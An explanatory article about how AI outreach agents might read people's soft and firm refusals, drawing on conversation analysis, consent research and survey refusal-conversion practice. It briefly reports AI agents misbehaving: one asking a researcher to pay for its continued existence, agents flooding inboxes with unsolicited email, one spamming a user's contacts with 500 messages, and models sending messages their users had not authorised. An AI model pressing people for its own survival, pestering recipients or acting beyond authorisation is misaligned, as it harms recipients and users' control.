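# How AI agents should tell a firm refusal from a provisional one when contacting people

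## Why is a refusal hard for an outreach agent to read?

An outreach agent is an AI system that starts or continues contact with people on someone's behalf, by email, text message, phone call or post. It usually combines a language model, the kind of program that underlies chatbots, with software that lets the model send messages, read the responses and act again. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the platform or service the agent uses to send messages. The recipient is the person the agent contacts, who usually hasn't asked to be contacted.

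By autumn 2026, agents were contacting people for quite different purposes. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reported a sales offer and a research request. One agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, a machine-made portrait for 20 US dollars, and another asked Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology for data on possibly fraudulent papers. Agents also raise funds. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* describes an email in which an agent asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to pay for its continued existence. Recruitment includes finding speakers and guests as well as filling jobs. According to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, founders' agents had their own chatroom at a New York dinner, where an agent named Rhea looked for podcast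 guests among the other agents, subject to their owners' consent, and promised to follow up afterwards. Agents run personal errands too. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that book the table, pay the deposit and call the pharmacy while the user is at work.

In all of these, people sometimes decline, and they seldom do it in a form that a program can file without interpreting it.

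### One invitation, six replies

Suppose a user is organising a conference on river floods and needs a speaker for a session in June. In January, the user's outreach agent emails a flood researcher the user has never met and invites her to speak. The agent might get any of the six responses below, each of which has one reading that means it should leave her alone and another that means it need not.

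| What comes back | She may want contact to end | Another approach may be fine |
|---|---|---|
| "No, and please don't write again" | She wants nothing more from this sender | Hardly, for this talk; an unrelated request from someone else is less clear |
| "Not now, I'm swamped" | She is declining without giving offence | Her grant deadline passes in February and June would suit her |
| "Sounds interesting, I'll think about it" | She is closing the exchange politely and will not come | She is interested and would be glad of a reminder |
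| An unsubscribe click | She wants no mail of any kind from this sender | She took the invitation for a newsletter |
| A reply from an assistant: "She is unable to accept" | She read the invitation and said no | The assistant applied a standing rule and she never saw it |
| Silence | She read it and chose not to answer | The email went to her spam folder, or she forgot |

Something similar to this example has already happened. Gaskell, an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw, pitched a Semafor reporter a networking event that seven agents were organising under the supervision of three people. The OpenClaw Manchester event page lists Gaskell as organiser and host, alongside human speakers.

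A firm refusal is a no that ends contact on the matter, whether conveyed by words or by an act. A soft refusal is a no whose stated reason may change, or whose wording doesn't make clear whether it is final. A deferral puts the matter off, with or without a date or condition. "Firm" describes what the researcher wants, and bluntness is only one sign of it. "Not now, I'm swamped" is worded as a deferral, but she may mean never.

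An agent can learn little about a person's intention from silence. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, got dozens of emails from agents in one week and answered none. Inc. Russia, following an account in *Nature*, reports that he kept silent because there were so many and because he did not know how to respond to such a thing. Neither reason was a judgment of any particular email, but an agent waiting for his answer would have seen the same silence from someone who read its message and disliked it.

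Barnett's case is odder because he had specific reasons. According to Mint, he declined to share his data because it was sensitive and he did not know where it would end up. He declined even though the agent had already promised not to share the data. An eager agent could treat his second reason as an objection to meet, for example with a promise about storage, but a person whose reason could be answered is not always inviting an answer.

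The reply from an assistant is harder to read because the assistant may itself be a machine. Consumers have begun to let agents answer their email; Meta's service Muse passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to The Indian Express. A machine's refusal can also be less firm than it sounds. When the Semafor reporter asked Gaskell which other journalists it had contacted, the agent refused and called the list confidential. The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and the agent handed over the names. Persistence worked in that exchange, but that is a poor reason for a sender to persist with the researcher.

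### Meaning, permission and scope

The word "no" raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the person meant, what the sender may do while unsure of that meaning, and how much the refusal covers.

What the researcher meant by "Not now, I'm swamped" is a separate question from whether the agent may email her again. She could settle the first in a sentence if she chose to. Suppose the agent soundly estimates a 70% chance that she was politely saying no. That estimate doesn't determine whether the remaining 30% chance justifies a second email. The answer depends on how much a stranger's wish for quiet should weigh against a user's empty slot in June, and on law and custom, which treat a sales call differently from a colleague's question. Better language models may improve the estimate, but that alone would not settle whether to send the email.

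The scope of a refusal is what it covers: this request, this topic, this channel, this sender, or all senders of a certain kind. Scope can be unclear even when everything else about the refusal is clear. "No, and please don't write again" clearly declines the June session, but it is much less clear whether it also rules out next year's conference, a letter by post, or an email from a colleague of the user who doesn't know about the exchange. The unsubscribe click is hard to read for a different reason, which is that only the researcher knows why she clicked. The sender can still stop the mail without knowing why.

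Software has to settle all three questions somewhere, even if its developers never listed them. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source projects for personal agents and traced what happens after a person turns down a suggestion. In one of them, an assistant called Leon, a language model first judges whether the reply is a refusal. If so, the program makes similar suggestions less often and waits longer between them. The model's judgment settles meaning, the longer wait settles permission, and what the program counts as "similar" settles scope. These agents were addressing their own users, who can open the settings or switch to another assistant, but a researcher who gets an invitation from a stranger's agent has no such control over it.

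An agent that is unsure what a refusal means can make two errors. It can treat a firm refusal as provisional (a false soft reading) and contact someone who wanted it to stop, or treat a provisional refusal as final (a false firm reading) and drop someone who would have welcomed another approach. Feng and colleagues note that Leon's model could misread a hesitant "maybe later" in either direction. Mistakes about scope do similar damage. If the researcher meant "no more email" and the agent records "not this session", it will email again in the autumn.

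An agent can mistake a firm refusal for a provisional one even when the wording is explicit. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a classifier built to spot evasive answers by politicians, and lists 12 clear non-replies that the classifier labelled "ambivalent". One of them, from 1992, opens with "I'm not going to go into that" and continues with a complaint that the questioner wants to assign blame. The paper suggests that the classifier may have treated the talk about blame as partial engagement with the question. If so, the speaker's explanation made the refusal look softer. Twelve errors by one classifier on political interviews don't show how often an outreach agent would make this mistake. But people often explain why they are declining an invitation, and an agent could misread those explanations in the same way.

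Some evidence also suggests that agents lean towards making contact. Olieslagers and colleagues, who work for the company behind an assistant called Fo, tested agents in a simulated world of businesses and people. Some tasks were traps in which the user's wording leaned towards sending a message without authorising it, as in "see what Dana thinks" about a draft that the user had not approved. The agent should have asked first. Three language models with only a basic instruction avoided a violation in 45%, 68% and 65% of the runs on these traps. On the matched tasks across the whole trust test, where acting was right, the same models went ahead 94% to 95% of the time. The exact figures deserve some caution because the traps were designed to tempt the agents and the company has a product to compare. Still, these models had trouble with an unclear yes from their own user, who was available to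 answer questions, and the researcher who said "I'll think about it" is harder to read and harder to ask.

The same evaluation also shows where pressure to persist comes from. It counts an early stop on an errand as a failure, and its examples of ordinary setbacks include a vendor who never writes back. Persisting makes sense with a vendor, since a business generally wants customers to reach it. But a researcher has no obligation to reply, and her silence may mean no. An agent that learned to persist on errands would need to distinguish these two kinds of silence, which it can't do from the silence alone.

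### What differs from a human caller

Salespeople, fundraisers and survey interviewers have long misread refusals too. Several things about agents make the problem worse.

One difference between agents and human callers is that trying again takes an agent almost no effort. A human who rings a fourth time spends an hour that could have gone to someone else and has to listen to the person sigh, both of which discourage another call. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on agents as market participants, adds that agents can operate without rest, carry on many interactions at once, and be created on demand. In early 2026, the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). That was a malfunction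 rather than a misread refusal, but a human assistant would have stopped well before 500 messages.

Limited memory is another difficulty. A person who has heard "please don't write again" tends to remember it, partly because it stings. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next except what the surrounding software stores and supplies again. Even within one long session, the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, fills up. Many systems then run compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary, and a short instruction can be lost. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) measured this with the model Sonnet 4.6, using a prompt that told it to keep safety rules while compressing. After one round, 53% of the rules survived, and after five rounds, 10% did. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites separate tests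 in which compaction preserved 17% of the user's constraints on average. These tests did not include recipients asking not to be contacted, but there is little reason to expect that the researcher's one line, among two hundred replies from other possible speakers, would fare better than a rule the prompt told the model to keep.

Email hides tone of voice from human organisers too, so the agent's disadvantage there is smaller than it first seems. Its lack of shared history with the researcher matters more. A colleague who has known her for ten years knows that she is always swamped and says yes to half of what she gets, or that she has not travelled since her second child. The agent has only her words, and people word refusals to spare feelings, by apologising, hedging and explaining before they say no. Language models refuse differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of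 the models' refusals were explicit, about 3% opened with a softening explanation, and none contained a hedge. A model that refuses this way may still be good at reading people's gentler refusals, since producing and understanding are separate skills, but its own way of saying no is a bad guide to the researcher's.

The last difference is that refusing one agent doesn't stop the others. A person who tells a charity's caller to stop has usually dealt with the only charity bothering her. But Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that Sebo estimated he had received about 40 emails in a week from agents on a single platform, iLands, some within half an hour of each other. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, printed letters from two agents that each called itself an autonomous AI and offered him a finding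 about how websites keep bots out. Each such email can be a polite first approach from the sender's side, even though the recipient may have been refusing other agents all week and has no obvious way to refuse them all at once. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed spreading the word online, before the next training run, that he does not respond to emails from AI agents.

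## How do people refuse without saying no?

People usually accept an invitation quickly and in few words, and decline one with hesitation, thanks and a reason. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk in detail, call the acceptance a "preferred" response and the refusal a "dispreferred" one. The terms describe how people build their answers, not what anyone wants. In an example from *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015), someone feels obliged to offer the last chocolate and hopes the other person won't take it, but yes is still the preferred answer.

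### An invitation declined, part by part

Suppose the organiser of the flood conference phones the researcher personally and asks whether she would speak in June. If she wants to come, she will probably say "I'd love to", perhaps before the organiser has finished the sentence. If she doesn't, she may pause for half a second before answering, "Well, it's really kind of you to think of me, but I've got a grant deadline and I don't think I can manage it."

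*Just say no?* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999) lists four parts that such refusals tend to have, though a given refusal may contain only some of them. The half-second of silence is the delay. "Well" is the preface, which signals that something unwelcome is coming. The thanks are a palliative, or softener, and an apology or a half-promise ("not today, but tomorrow") can serve the same purpose. The grant deadline is the account, or reason. It presents her as unable rather than unwilling to come, which avoids blaming anyone or devaluing the invitation. "I don't think" weakens her claim that she can't come. Although she never says "no", the organiser will start looking for another speaker.

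The early parts also give the person asking a chance to back down before being refused. In one recording that Kitzinger and Frith reproduce, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers himself, "Probably not". In another, a woman asks a friend to phone somebody that night, gets a lukewarm "yeah", and begs "please" as if the friend had refused.

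The evidence on timing is less clear. Kitzinger and Frith, following earlier work, wrote that a pause of 200 milliseconds signals a coming refusal. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, tested this kind of claim on 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations and suggestions in recorded phone calls. The most common gap before a refusal did not differ systematically from the most common gap before an acceptance, and refusals became more common than acceptances only after gaps of about 700 milliseconds. Hedged answers were more likely after pauses longer than 300 milliseconds, but people hedge acceptances as well as refusals.

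Bögels and colleagues took real requests and invitations from Dutch phone calls, spliced in a "yes" or a "no" after either 300 milliseconds or a full second of silence, and recorded the brain activity of 32 listeners. Compared with a quick "yes", a quick "no" set off the response that usually accompanies an unexpected word. After a full second, this difference disappeared. So a long pause makes a refusal unsurprising, but not certain. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of talk in the Australian language Garrwa, notes that silence can also come from puzzlement or mishearing.

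### Does a refusal need the word "no"?

Kitzinger and Frith criticised courses that taught young women to prevent date rape by saying "no" firmly and without explanation. In their focus groups, 58 female school and university students talked about turning down sex. Few described giving a flat no. They expected to sound arrogant or feel foolish if they did, and they recommended excuses such as a headache, tiredness or a period. Many favoured "not ready yet". One student, Cath, advised giving a "no" that meant "not now" and avoiding any suggestion that she would never want to.

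Kitzinger and Frith argue that the students were refusing sex the way people refuse nearly everything, although the courses treated this as a failure to communicate. They support the argument with other researchers' recordings of ordinary talk. In one, a speaker offers to show someone a computer and teach them some programming. After a pause, the other person says they doubt they want to get "all that involved", and the first speaker insists that it's really interesting. Trying to persuade someone to do something makes sense only if you have understood that they don't want to do it. Likewise, a sender whose follow-up argues with a recipient's reason can hardly claim to have missed the refusal.

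Kitzinger and Frith conclude that the word "no" is neither sufficient nor necessary for people to hear a refusal, and that insisting on it does harm because it requires women to refuse in a way that most people find rude and lets a man who has ignored every other sign claim that he was never refused. An outreach agent that keeps writing until the recipient types "no" or "stop" would follow the principle they criticise. Such a rule is attractive because software can check it easily, but it would make the agent treat a polite refusal as permission to continue.

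Most people avoid a plain "no" when they refuse, but a sizeable minority use one. Bögels and colleagues report that simple "no" responses made up 25% of all dispreferred responses, such as refusals, in the phone calls Kendrick and Torreira studied. *Just Say, “Um . . . I’m Sorry. I Really Don’t Have Time!”* (Hartnett and Fiedler, 2010), a small student project, found a similar share among strangers. The two students asked 80 people at a Canadian university to fill in a survey, and 42 refused. Of those, 71% included a softener, 69% gave a reason and 21% used an assertive "no", sometimes with a "sorry" attached. The percentages are rough, because the students coded the answers on the spot and left out anyone who simply kept walking. But the study is relevant to outreach agents, which often do something similar when they ask strangers for a few minutes of their time.

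Kitzinger and Frith had only women's accounts, so they could argue but not show that men understand indirect refusals too. O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006) addressed that gap in *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, using two focus groups of young men. The men recognised refusals that lacked the word "no", including very subtle ones that involved no words at all. This undermines the miscommunication model, which explains rape as the result of a man mistaking a woman's failure to say "no" for consent. If men can recognise such refusals, "she never said no" is a poor excuse. A later paper by O'Byrne, Hansen and Rapley, *If a girl doesn't say ‘no’…*, analyses the claim of "not knowing" as a device that young men use to excuse rape.

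Two focus groups can show that some young men have this ability, but not how common it is. A man who can explain an indirect refusal at leisure in a focus group may still disregard one when he wants something. Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that had used recordings of actual sexual refusals, so neither study could compare what people say about refusals with what they do.

The four-part pattern came from recordings of everyday invitations and offers, and Kitzinger and Frith extended it to sex. A conference invitation is close to those original cases, although far less is at stake than in a sexual refusal. Applying the pattern to writing is harder, because it was found in speech. *Dispreferred responses when texting* (Rendle-Short, 2015) examined 329 exchanges of text messages and found that replies to a request or invitation that took more than a minute were much more likely to be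 a "no". A delay in email is much weaker evidence, since a reply after three hours may be a fast one, and a late yes may only mean that the person was on a plane. An agent reading email therefore loses almost all of the information in the delay, along with most of the "ums". It still has the softener and the reason, which were also by far the most common parts of the refusals that Hartnett and Fiedler studied.

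### Why people soften a refusal

The best-known explanation comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They start from "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A request for someone's time threatens that person's negative face. A refusal threatens the asker's positive face, because the asker may hear that the invitation, or the inviter, isn't worth the trouble. Brown and Levinson propose that speakers soften an act according to its weight, W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the culture takes the act to be. None of these terms measures how sure the speaker is, so a researcher who has firmly decided against June should,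 on this theory, still write a gentler reply to an eminent stranger than to an old friend.

Holtgraves (2000) argues in *Preference Organization and Reply Comprehension* that if "well" shows that the speaker is managing someone's face, it should help the hearer recognise the unwelcome meaning. On that view, softening is a sign of refusal, and a reader who discounts a no because it is softened is misreading it.

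The formula doesn't fit every case. In Hartnett and Fiedler's project, one asker was a blind woman and the other a sighted man, and the two students assumed that people would see her as less powerful. If so, Brown and Levinson's power term predicts that she would get plainer refusals, but the refusals she got were more elaborate. Of the 18 people who refused her, 8 used more than two of the four parts, compared with 1 of the 24 who refused him. This is only suggestive, because there was one asker of each kind and their tone of voice wasn't controlled, but sympathy seems to matter as well as rank.

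Fear can also affect how people refuse. The University of Ottawa's *Toxic masculinity* describes research on more than 800 undergraduates, in which 47.7% of those who had rejected someone online reported an aggressive response. Strangers sent 67% of the aggressive responses. People who have received one have reason to sound friendlier than they feel when they refuse someone again.

These people were all refusing another person, not a machine. A recipient who knows that software wrote the invitation has less need to save face and may answer more bluntly. But if the agent writes in the user's name, the recipient is still refusing a person.

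Linguists commonly classify the wording of refusals using the list in *Pragmatic Transfer in ESL Refusals* (1990) by Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz, who gave 60 Japanese and American participants written situations and had them fill in the refusal. The table shows the main types, with invented examples for the flood researcher.

| Type of refusal | What she might write |
|---|---|
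| Direct | "No", "I can't" |
| Regret | "I'm so sorry" |
| Wish | "I wish I could be there" |
| Reason | "I have a grant deadline" |
| Alternative | "Have you tried my colleague in Delft?" |
| Condition | "If you'd asked before Christmas, I'd have come" |
| Promise for the future | "Next time, definitely" |
| Principle | "I never fly to conferences" |
| Dissuasion | "My work would bore your audience" |
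| Acceptance that works as a refusal | "Sure, let's see how it goes" |
| Avoidance | "I'll think about it", a joke, no reply |

Several of these would look like openings to an eager reader, especially the promise, the vague acceptance and "I'll think about it". Beebe and colleagues set up situations that called for a refusal and recorded the wording people chose, so their results show that some people who are refusing write "I'll think about it". An agent would need to know how many of the people who write "I'll think about it" are refusing, which these results don't show.

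The list also treats thanks and compliments as additions that can't refuse anything on their own. Kitzinger and Frith disagree, and cite a lunch invitation that was answered with a pause, a "well" and "you're real sweet". The inviter then asked whether the other person had other plans. Both can be right, since the pause and the "well" probably signalled much of the refusal. An email that says only "How kind of you to think of me!" is harder to classify because it has neither.

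### Refusals that expect another offer

Some polite refusals invite a second attempt. Under taarof, the Persian code of courtesy, a guest may decline tea she wants and accept it when the host offers again. Researchers have begun to test language models on taarof. Gu Yueguo's *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990) describes a similar pattern in dinner invitations. The guest declines so as not to trouble the host, the host insists, and the guest accepts after a few rounds. A host who gave up at once might seem insincere. English speakers do something similar when offered the last slice of cake.

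These customs count against any universal rule that one no settles a matter, but they have little bearing on most outreach, which asks people for something instead of offering it. The guest who declines tea is giving up something for the host's sake, so the host has reason to suspect that she would like it. Repeating the offer can be generous because it lets her accept without looking greedy, and if the host has misjudged her, she only has to decline once more. The researcher who declines an invitation to speak is protecting her own time. A second request is rarely generous, because it asks for that time again and makes her go through the awkwardness of refusing twice.

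A speaking invitation is partly an offer and partly a request, since it comes with an audience and perhaps a fee but also asks for work. Sellers deliberately present a request as an offer when they describe a sales call as a free consultation. An agent can tell the two apart by what the recipient would have to give up by accepting, whatever the sender calls it. Ritual refusal also depends on two people who both know the ritual and usually complete it within one conversation, so a stranger's email a week later isn't part of it, even if the email is in Persian.

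### How far a soft answer can guide the sender

People who ask tend to underestimate how hard it is to refuse them. For *Rejecting unwanted romantic advances is more difficult than suitors realize* (2019), Vanessa Bohns and Lauren DeVincent surveyed 942 graduate students. According to Bohns's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 277 of them had either pursued someone in their field who wasn't interested or been the person pursued. Suitors believed their targets had felt freer and more comfortable saying no than targets reported feeling. Pacific Standard's *Workplace Suitors' Unwanted Advances Can Have Harmful Consequences* adds that 14% of those pursued had trouble focusing on their work afterwards.

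The suitors and the targets in that survey were different people recalling different events. Bohns and DeVincent therefore ran a second study, in which they randomly assigned 385 people to imagine one co-worker asking another out, as either the suitor or the target. The gap appeared again.

Refusing a colleague you'll see again is harder than refusing a stranger by email, so people may underestimate the difficulty of refusing by less in outreach. Still, a user who instructs an agent and thinks refusing is easy will expect uninterested people to say so, and will take a warm, vague reply as a sign of interest. Bohns and DeVincent didn't test this, but it follows naturally from their findings.

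Wanting a yes also affects how people read a reply. *Sexual arousal creates "tunnel vision"* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes four experiments in which single people watched a sexual or a nonsexual video and then chatted online with an attractive partner who was secretly working with the researchers. In one, the partner ended by saying they had enjoyed the chat but were going through a busy period. Participants who had watched the sexual video read such mixed messages more hopefully than those who had watched the nonsexual one. The effect disappeared when the partner sent a clear rejection, which Nautilus quotes as "You seem nice, but I'm looking for something different".

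That sentence contains a compliment and never uses the word "no", so people can recognise a softened refusal even when they would like a different answer. But in Birnbaum's pilot tests, which used softer rejections full of compliments, people often failed to register the rejection fully. Arousal can't mislead a language model, but an agent instructed to fill a June slot does have a goal that the hopeful reading would serve. Developers would have to measure whether this biases its reading.

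Even someone who recognized every refusal couldn't tell from the talk alone whether the speaker would refuse again in a year. Kitzinger and Frith acknowledge in a note that conversation analysts can't infer intentions from talk, though they can establish that the hearer treated an answer as a refusal. The stated reason isn't a reliable guide either, since the students in the focus groups offered headaches as excuses that men would accept, not as their real reasons.

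The researcher's thanks and her grant deadline are therefore good evidence that she is declining the June invitation. They are weak evidence that a better offer would change her mind or that she wants no further contact, because people who really are busy and people who will never come write the same thing. Finding out how many people are in each group requires asking again after they decline, as survey organisations have long done.

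## What has survey research learned from asking refusers again?

Survey organisations often go back to people who have declined, a practice they call refusal conversion, because surveys need answers from people who dislike surveys as well as from people who enjoy them. The profession has developed written rules for telling a final refusal from a provisional one, so that interviewers know whom they may approach again, and has counted how often the second request succeeds.

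### Hard and soft refusals

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers, distinguished hard refusals from soft ones in *Current Knowledge and Considerations Regarding Survey Refusals* (Dutwin, Loft and colleagues, 2014). A refusal is hard if the person asks to come off the list, says "do not call me again" or threatens legal action. After an explicit "never contact me again", the organisation should put the contact details on its internal do-not-call list and never try to persuade that person to take part. A refusal is generally soft if the person gives a reason that may change, such as "I'm sorry. I'm feeding the baby right now".

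Many refusals fall between these two. Someone may refuse adamantly without asking for the calls to stop, and the task force would leave that person alone too. If the adamant refusal came from another member of the household, some researchers call again, hoping someone else will answer. This makes some sense on a shared landline, since a husband's refusal is little evidence of his wife's view.

The task force is less consistent about anger. It first warns that treating angry people as hard refusers may be a mistake, because a study by Dutwin and Herrmann found that less angry refusers were no easier to convert. Later it treats anger as a clear sign of a hard refusal. The first passage uses "hard" to mean that another call is unlikely to succeed, and the second uses it to mean that another call would wrong the person. An angry person who would give in to a second call is a hard refuser only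 in the second sense. An outreach agent trained on which recipients eventually said yes would learn only the first sense.

Lack of interest is just as hard to classify. The task force's summary lists it among the temporary reasons that organisations often treat as soft, but Dutwin and Herrmann grouped "no interest" with the reasons unlikely to change. The task force lets each organisation decide which refusals count as soft, but advises against calling again when in doubt.

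Another of its tests is what the person knew when she refused. If she had heard what the survey was for, and was the person the survey was meant to reach, the task force thinks that she is unlikely to change her mind and that it may be right to treat her answer as final. Calling again is easier to justify if she hung up before the interviewer could explain. The flood researcher has read her invitation, so by this test her "Not now, I'm swamped" looks final. But she may not stay swamped, which makes the same answer soft.

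The task force expects that a person who asks never to be called again usually means the request to cover every study the organisation runs, but large organisations may find a single do-not-call list impractical. As many as 15% of landline numbers are reassigned each year, so an old entry may block calls to someone who never refused.

### How a refusal becomes a "call back"

Survey organisations give each contact attempt an interim code and each case a final code when the survey ends. They use the interim code to help decide whether to call again, and the final code to calculate the response rate, which is the share of eligible people who took part.

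The interim code given to a silent hang-up can affect how many more calls the person gets. The task force cites Dutwin and Herrmann's finding that in over half of initial telephone refusals, the person says "hello" and then hangs up without another word. (Elsewhere it cites the same study for "as many as two-thirds".) Such a person hasn't explicitly refused and may have taken the interviewer for a salesperson. Organisations often code the case as a "call back" because, the task force says, refusals often go to a small team of specially trained interviewers who couldn't handle so many. The hang-ups stay with the regular interviewers, who may call many more times than they would if the cases had been coded as refusals.

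Most hang-ups are probably refusals. In *Phone Interview Hang Ups During Introduction*, O'Hare and Buck (2009) studied calls by the audience-research company Arbitron, where roughly half the people reached hung up within the first five sentences. 90% of those cases ended as refusals. That figure may overstate how many people refused a second time, because under AAPOR's rules a case recorded as a refusal stays one even if nobody answers the phone again. But it gives little evidence that people who hang up are waiting for a better moment.

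AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) warns against mixing the result of a call with the next step. "General callback", for example, is an instruction to call again. It doesn't show whether the person hung up, asked for another time or never answered, so an organisation that records only the instruction can't tell later who refused.

A similar problem arises when people politely put the interviewer off. The task force recognises that someone who suggests a more convenient time may be refusing, but it still tells interviewers to record a request for later contact and add a note if they suspect a refusal. When the survey ends, AAPOR recommends counting an appointment that never led to an interview as a refusal, unless there is specific evidence otherwise. This keeps the published response rate accurate, but it happens after the calls have ended, so it can't prevent unwanted ones.

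Interviewers may also help to produce these put-offs. Conrad, Broome and colleagues (2013), in *Interviewer speech and the success of survey invitations*, analysed 1,380 recorded invitations from five University of Michigan surveys. Interviewers interrupted people more in calls that ended with a scheduled call-back, apparently to prevent a refusal. The study was observational, so it can't show that the interruptions caused the call-backs. An agent could do something similar in writing by asking "Would March suit you better?" before the researcher has said whether she wants to speak at all. She may find it easier to agree to March than to refuse outright, and the agent would then have a deferral that came largely from its own suggestion.

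Survey organisations and their interviewers can have financial reasons to call refusers again. In a large US telephone survey, Stec and Lavrakas found that an interview with someone who first refused and later agreed cost about a third as much as an ordinary interview. This makes sense because a refuser's number is already known to reach a household, while many new numbers reach nobody. Some organisations also pay interviewers extra to try to convert refusers, so the people who class a refusal as soft may gain from the calls that follow.

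The coding rules for BRFSS, a US health survey, let interviewers close a household's case after one attempt if the refusal is hard, but other refusals can stay open for up to 15 attempts on a landline (*Disposition Table*).

A category for hard refusals protects people only if it changes what the software does. The outcome table for queXS, a telephone survey system from the Australian research consortium ACSPRI, defines a hard refusal as one in which the person says "do not call again". Yet the table gives hard and soft refusals the same settings, with a delay of 10,080 minutes (one week) and "yes" to trying the number again. A careful organisation could override these settings, but unless it does, the label doesn't affect when the system would call next.

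*Disposition Codes and Outcome Rates* (Burton, Chang and Nishimura, 2025) lists the codes used by the University of Michigan's survey unit. They include an interim code for initial resistance and several codes for final refusals, one of which rules out any attempt to change the person's mind. Some codes also set a flag called "Ever Resist". A similar flag would let an agent see an earlier refusal even after several unanswered messages.

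### How often do refusers change their minds?

Dutwin and colleagues put the usual success rate for conversion attempts in telephone surveys at about 10% to 30%. This rate overstates how often people change their minds, because a different member of the household may answer the second time. Research on the European Social Survey found that conversion worked better when this happened, particularly after hard refusals.

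Success rates are often higher among people who already know the survey. *Refusal conversion* (Voorpostel, 2019) describes how the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same households every year, handles refusals. Experienced interviewers with extra training try again with about 80% of the households that refuse. Between 2005 and 2015, 19% to 61% of these households went on to complete the household questionnaire, depending on the year. Many of them had taken part before. The panel generally does not contact households again if they refuse in writing or by calling its hotline, and managers sometimes spare those that were clearly annoyed. If an agent applied the rule about written refusals to email, it would treat every reply that declines as final. That is probably too strict, since replying to an email takes much less effort than sending a letter, but both involve more thought than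 an answer on the doorstep.

The reason people give for refusing helps predict whether they will change their minds. Lipps (2012), in *Using Information from Telephone Panel Surveys to Predict Reasons for Refusal*, reports that Dutwin and Herrmann converted 45% of those who had said they were too busy and 31% of those who had said they weren't interested. In the Swiss panel, the odds of converting an individual were 74% lower after "no interest" than after other reasons. "Too busy" is therefore the more hopeful answer, but most of the people who gave it in Dutwin and Herrmann's study still didn't take part later.

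The evidence is less clear on whether people who say they are "too busy" really are. Lipps cites work by Couper suggesting that they tend to have less free time, and that people who say "not interested" tend to care less about politics. Other studies he reviews found little sign that busy people take part in surveys less often. "Too busy" may just be an acceptable excuse, like the students' headaches. Conversion rates can't settle this, because some people who agree the second time may have meant their first no and then given in.

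Waiting seems to help a little. Triplett and colleagues found that, in nine national surveys run by the University of Maryland, repeat requests succeeded least often in the first six days after a refusal. Success was higher from the seventh day to about the eighteenth, then fell again. Other differences between early and late attempts may explain part of this, because organisations tend to hurry when a survey is about to close. A Californian health survey randomly assigned refusers to a wait of one, two or three weeks and found almost no difference. These results support waiting about a week, but they give little reason to think a longer wait would win over many more people.

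Many organisations give refusals to a different, more experienced interviewer, but the task force found only anecdotal evidence that some interviewers are better than others at persuading refusers to take part. In one study, interviewers who listened to a recording of the original refusal did no better than those who didn't, and possibly worse. In another, letters tailored to the refuser did worse than a general letter that appealed to a sense of community. A language model can write a personal answer to every objection in seconds, but these findings give no reason to expect that such answers would persuade more people.

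The benefit to the survey is also uncertain. Converted refusers leave more questions unanswered, although three studies that checked answers against records found theirs no less accurate than other people's. Including them usually changes a survey's overall averages very little. In the Swiss panel, conversion increased the number of participating households by 1.5% to 15%, but Voorpostel found no strong evidence that it makes samples more representative. This weakens the usual justification for asking refusers again.

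### Is it wrong to ask again?

In *Improving Survey Response* (2010), a book based on the European Social Survey, Stoop, Billiet, Koch and Fitzgerald defend asking refusers again. According to Voorpostel's summary, they argue that a second request isn't unethical, because refusers generally don't feel harassed by it and many then cooperate. If they are right, a strict rule against asking again would protect people from something most of them don't mind.

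A high rate of cooperation is weaker support for asking refusers again than it seems. A person may agree because the first call came at a bad time, or because refusing twice felt too awkward. How refusers felt about being asked again is better evidence, but the people most likely to object are those who refuse again, and they are the least likely to answer a researcher's questions about it. Even if most refusers don't mind, that doesn't settle whether to ask again, because those who do mind have already tried once to end the contact.

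Dutwin and colleagues accept refusal conversion but acknowledge that a refusal may be a request for privacy, which asking again can violate. They also cite the Belmont Report, the 1978 statement of principles behind US rules on research with people, which requires researchers to respect a person's right to decide for herself. They defend a second request on the grounds that it can give someone the information she needs to decide. This defence works well for a person who hung up after "hello", but much less well for someone who heard the whole request and declined.

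For this reason the task force advises against repeated conversion attempts, in which an organisation asks again after a person has refused twice. It had heard that some organisations make such attempts, but knew of no evidence on how well they work. The limit applies to refusals, not calls. Triplett and colleagues found that converting one refuser took almost five calls on average. Even unanswered calls can be a burden. In one Missouri case, four calls to an answering machine counted as harassment under state law.

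### What carries over to an outreach agent

An outreach agent usually has a weaker case for asking again than a survey. A survey that draws its sample at random can't simply replace a refuser with someone more willing, because the replacement wouldn't have had a known chance of selection, whereas the conference organiser can invite another flood researcher. Surveys can also claim to serve the public. A conference on floods might do that to some extent, but a sales offer generally doesn't.

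University ethics boards also review some surveys before they start, and may limit the number of contact attempts. This protection is uneven because US rules exempt many surveys and boards interpret the rules differently. But a user who asks an agent to fill a speaking slot doesn't normally have to justify the follow-up plan to anyone.

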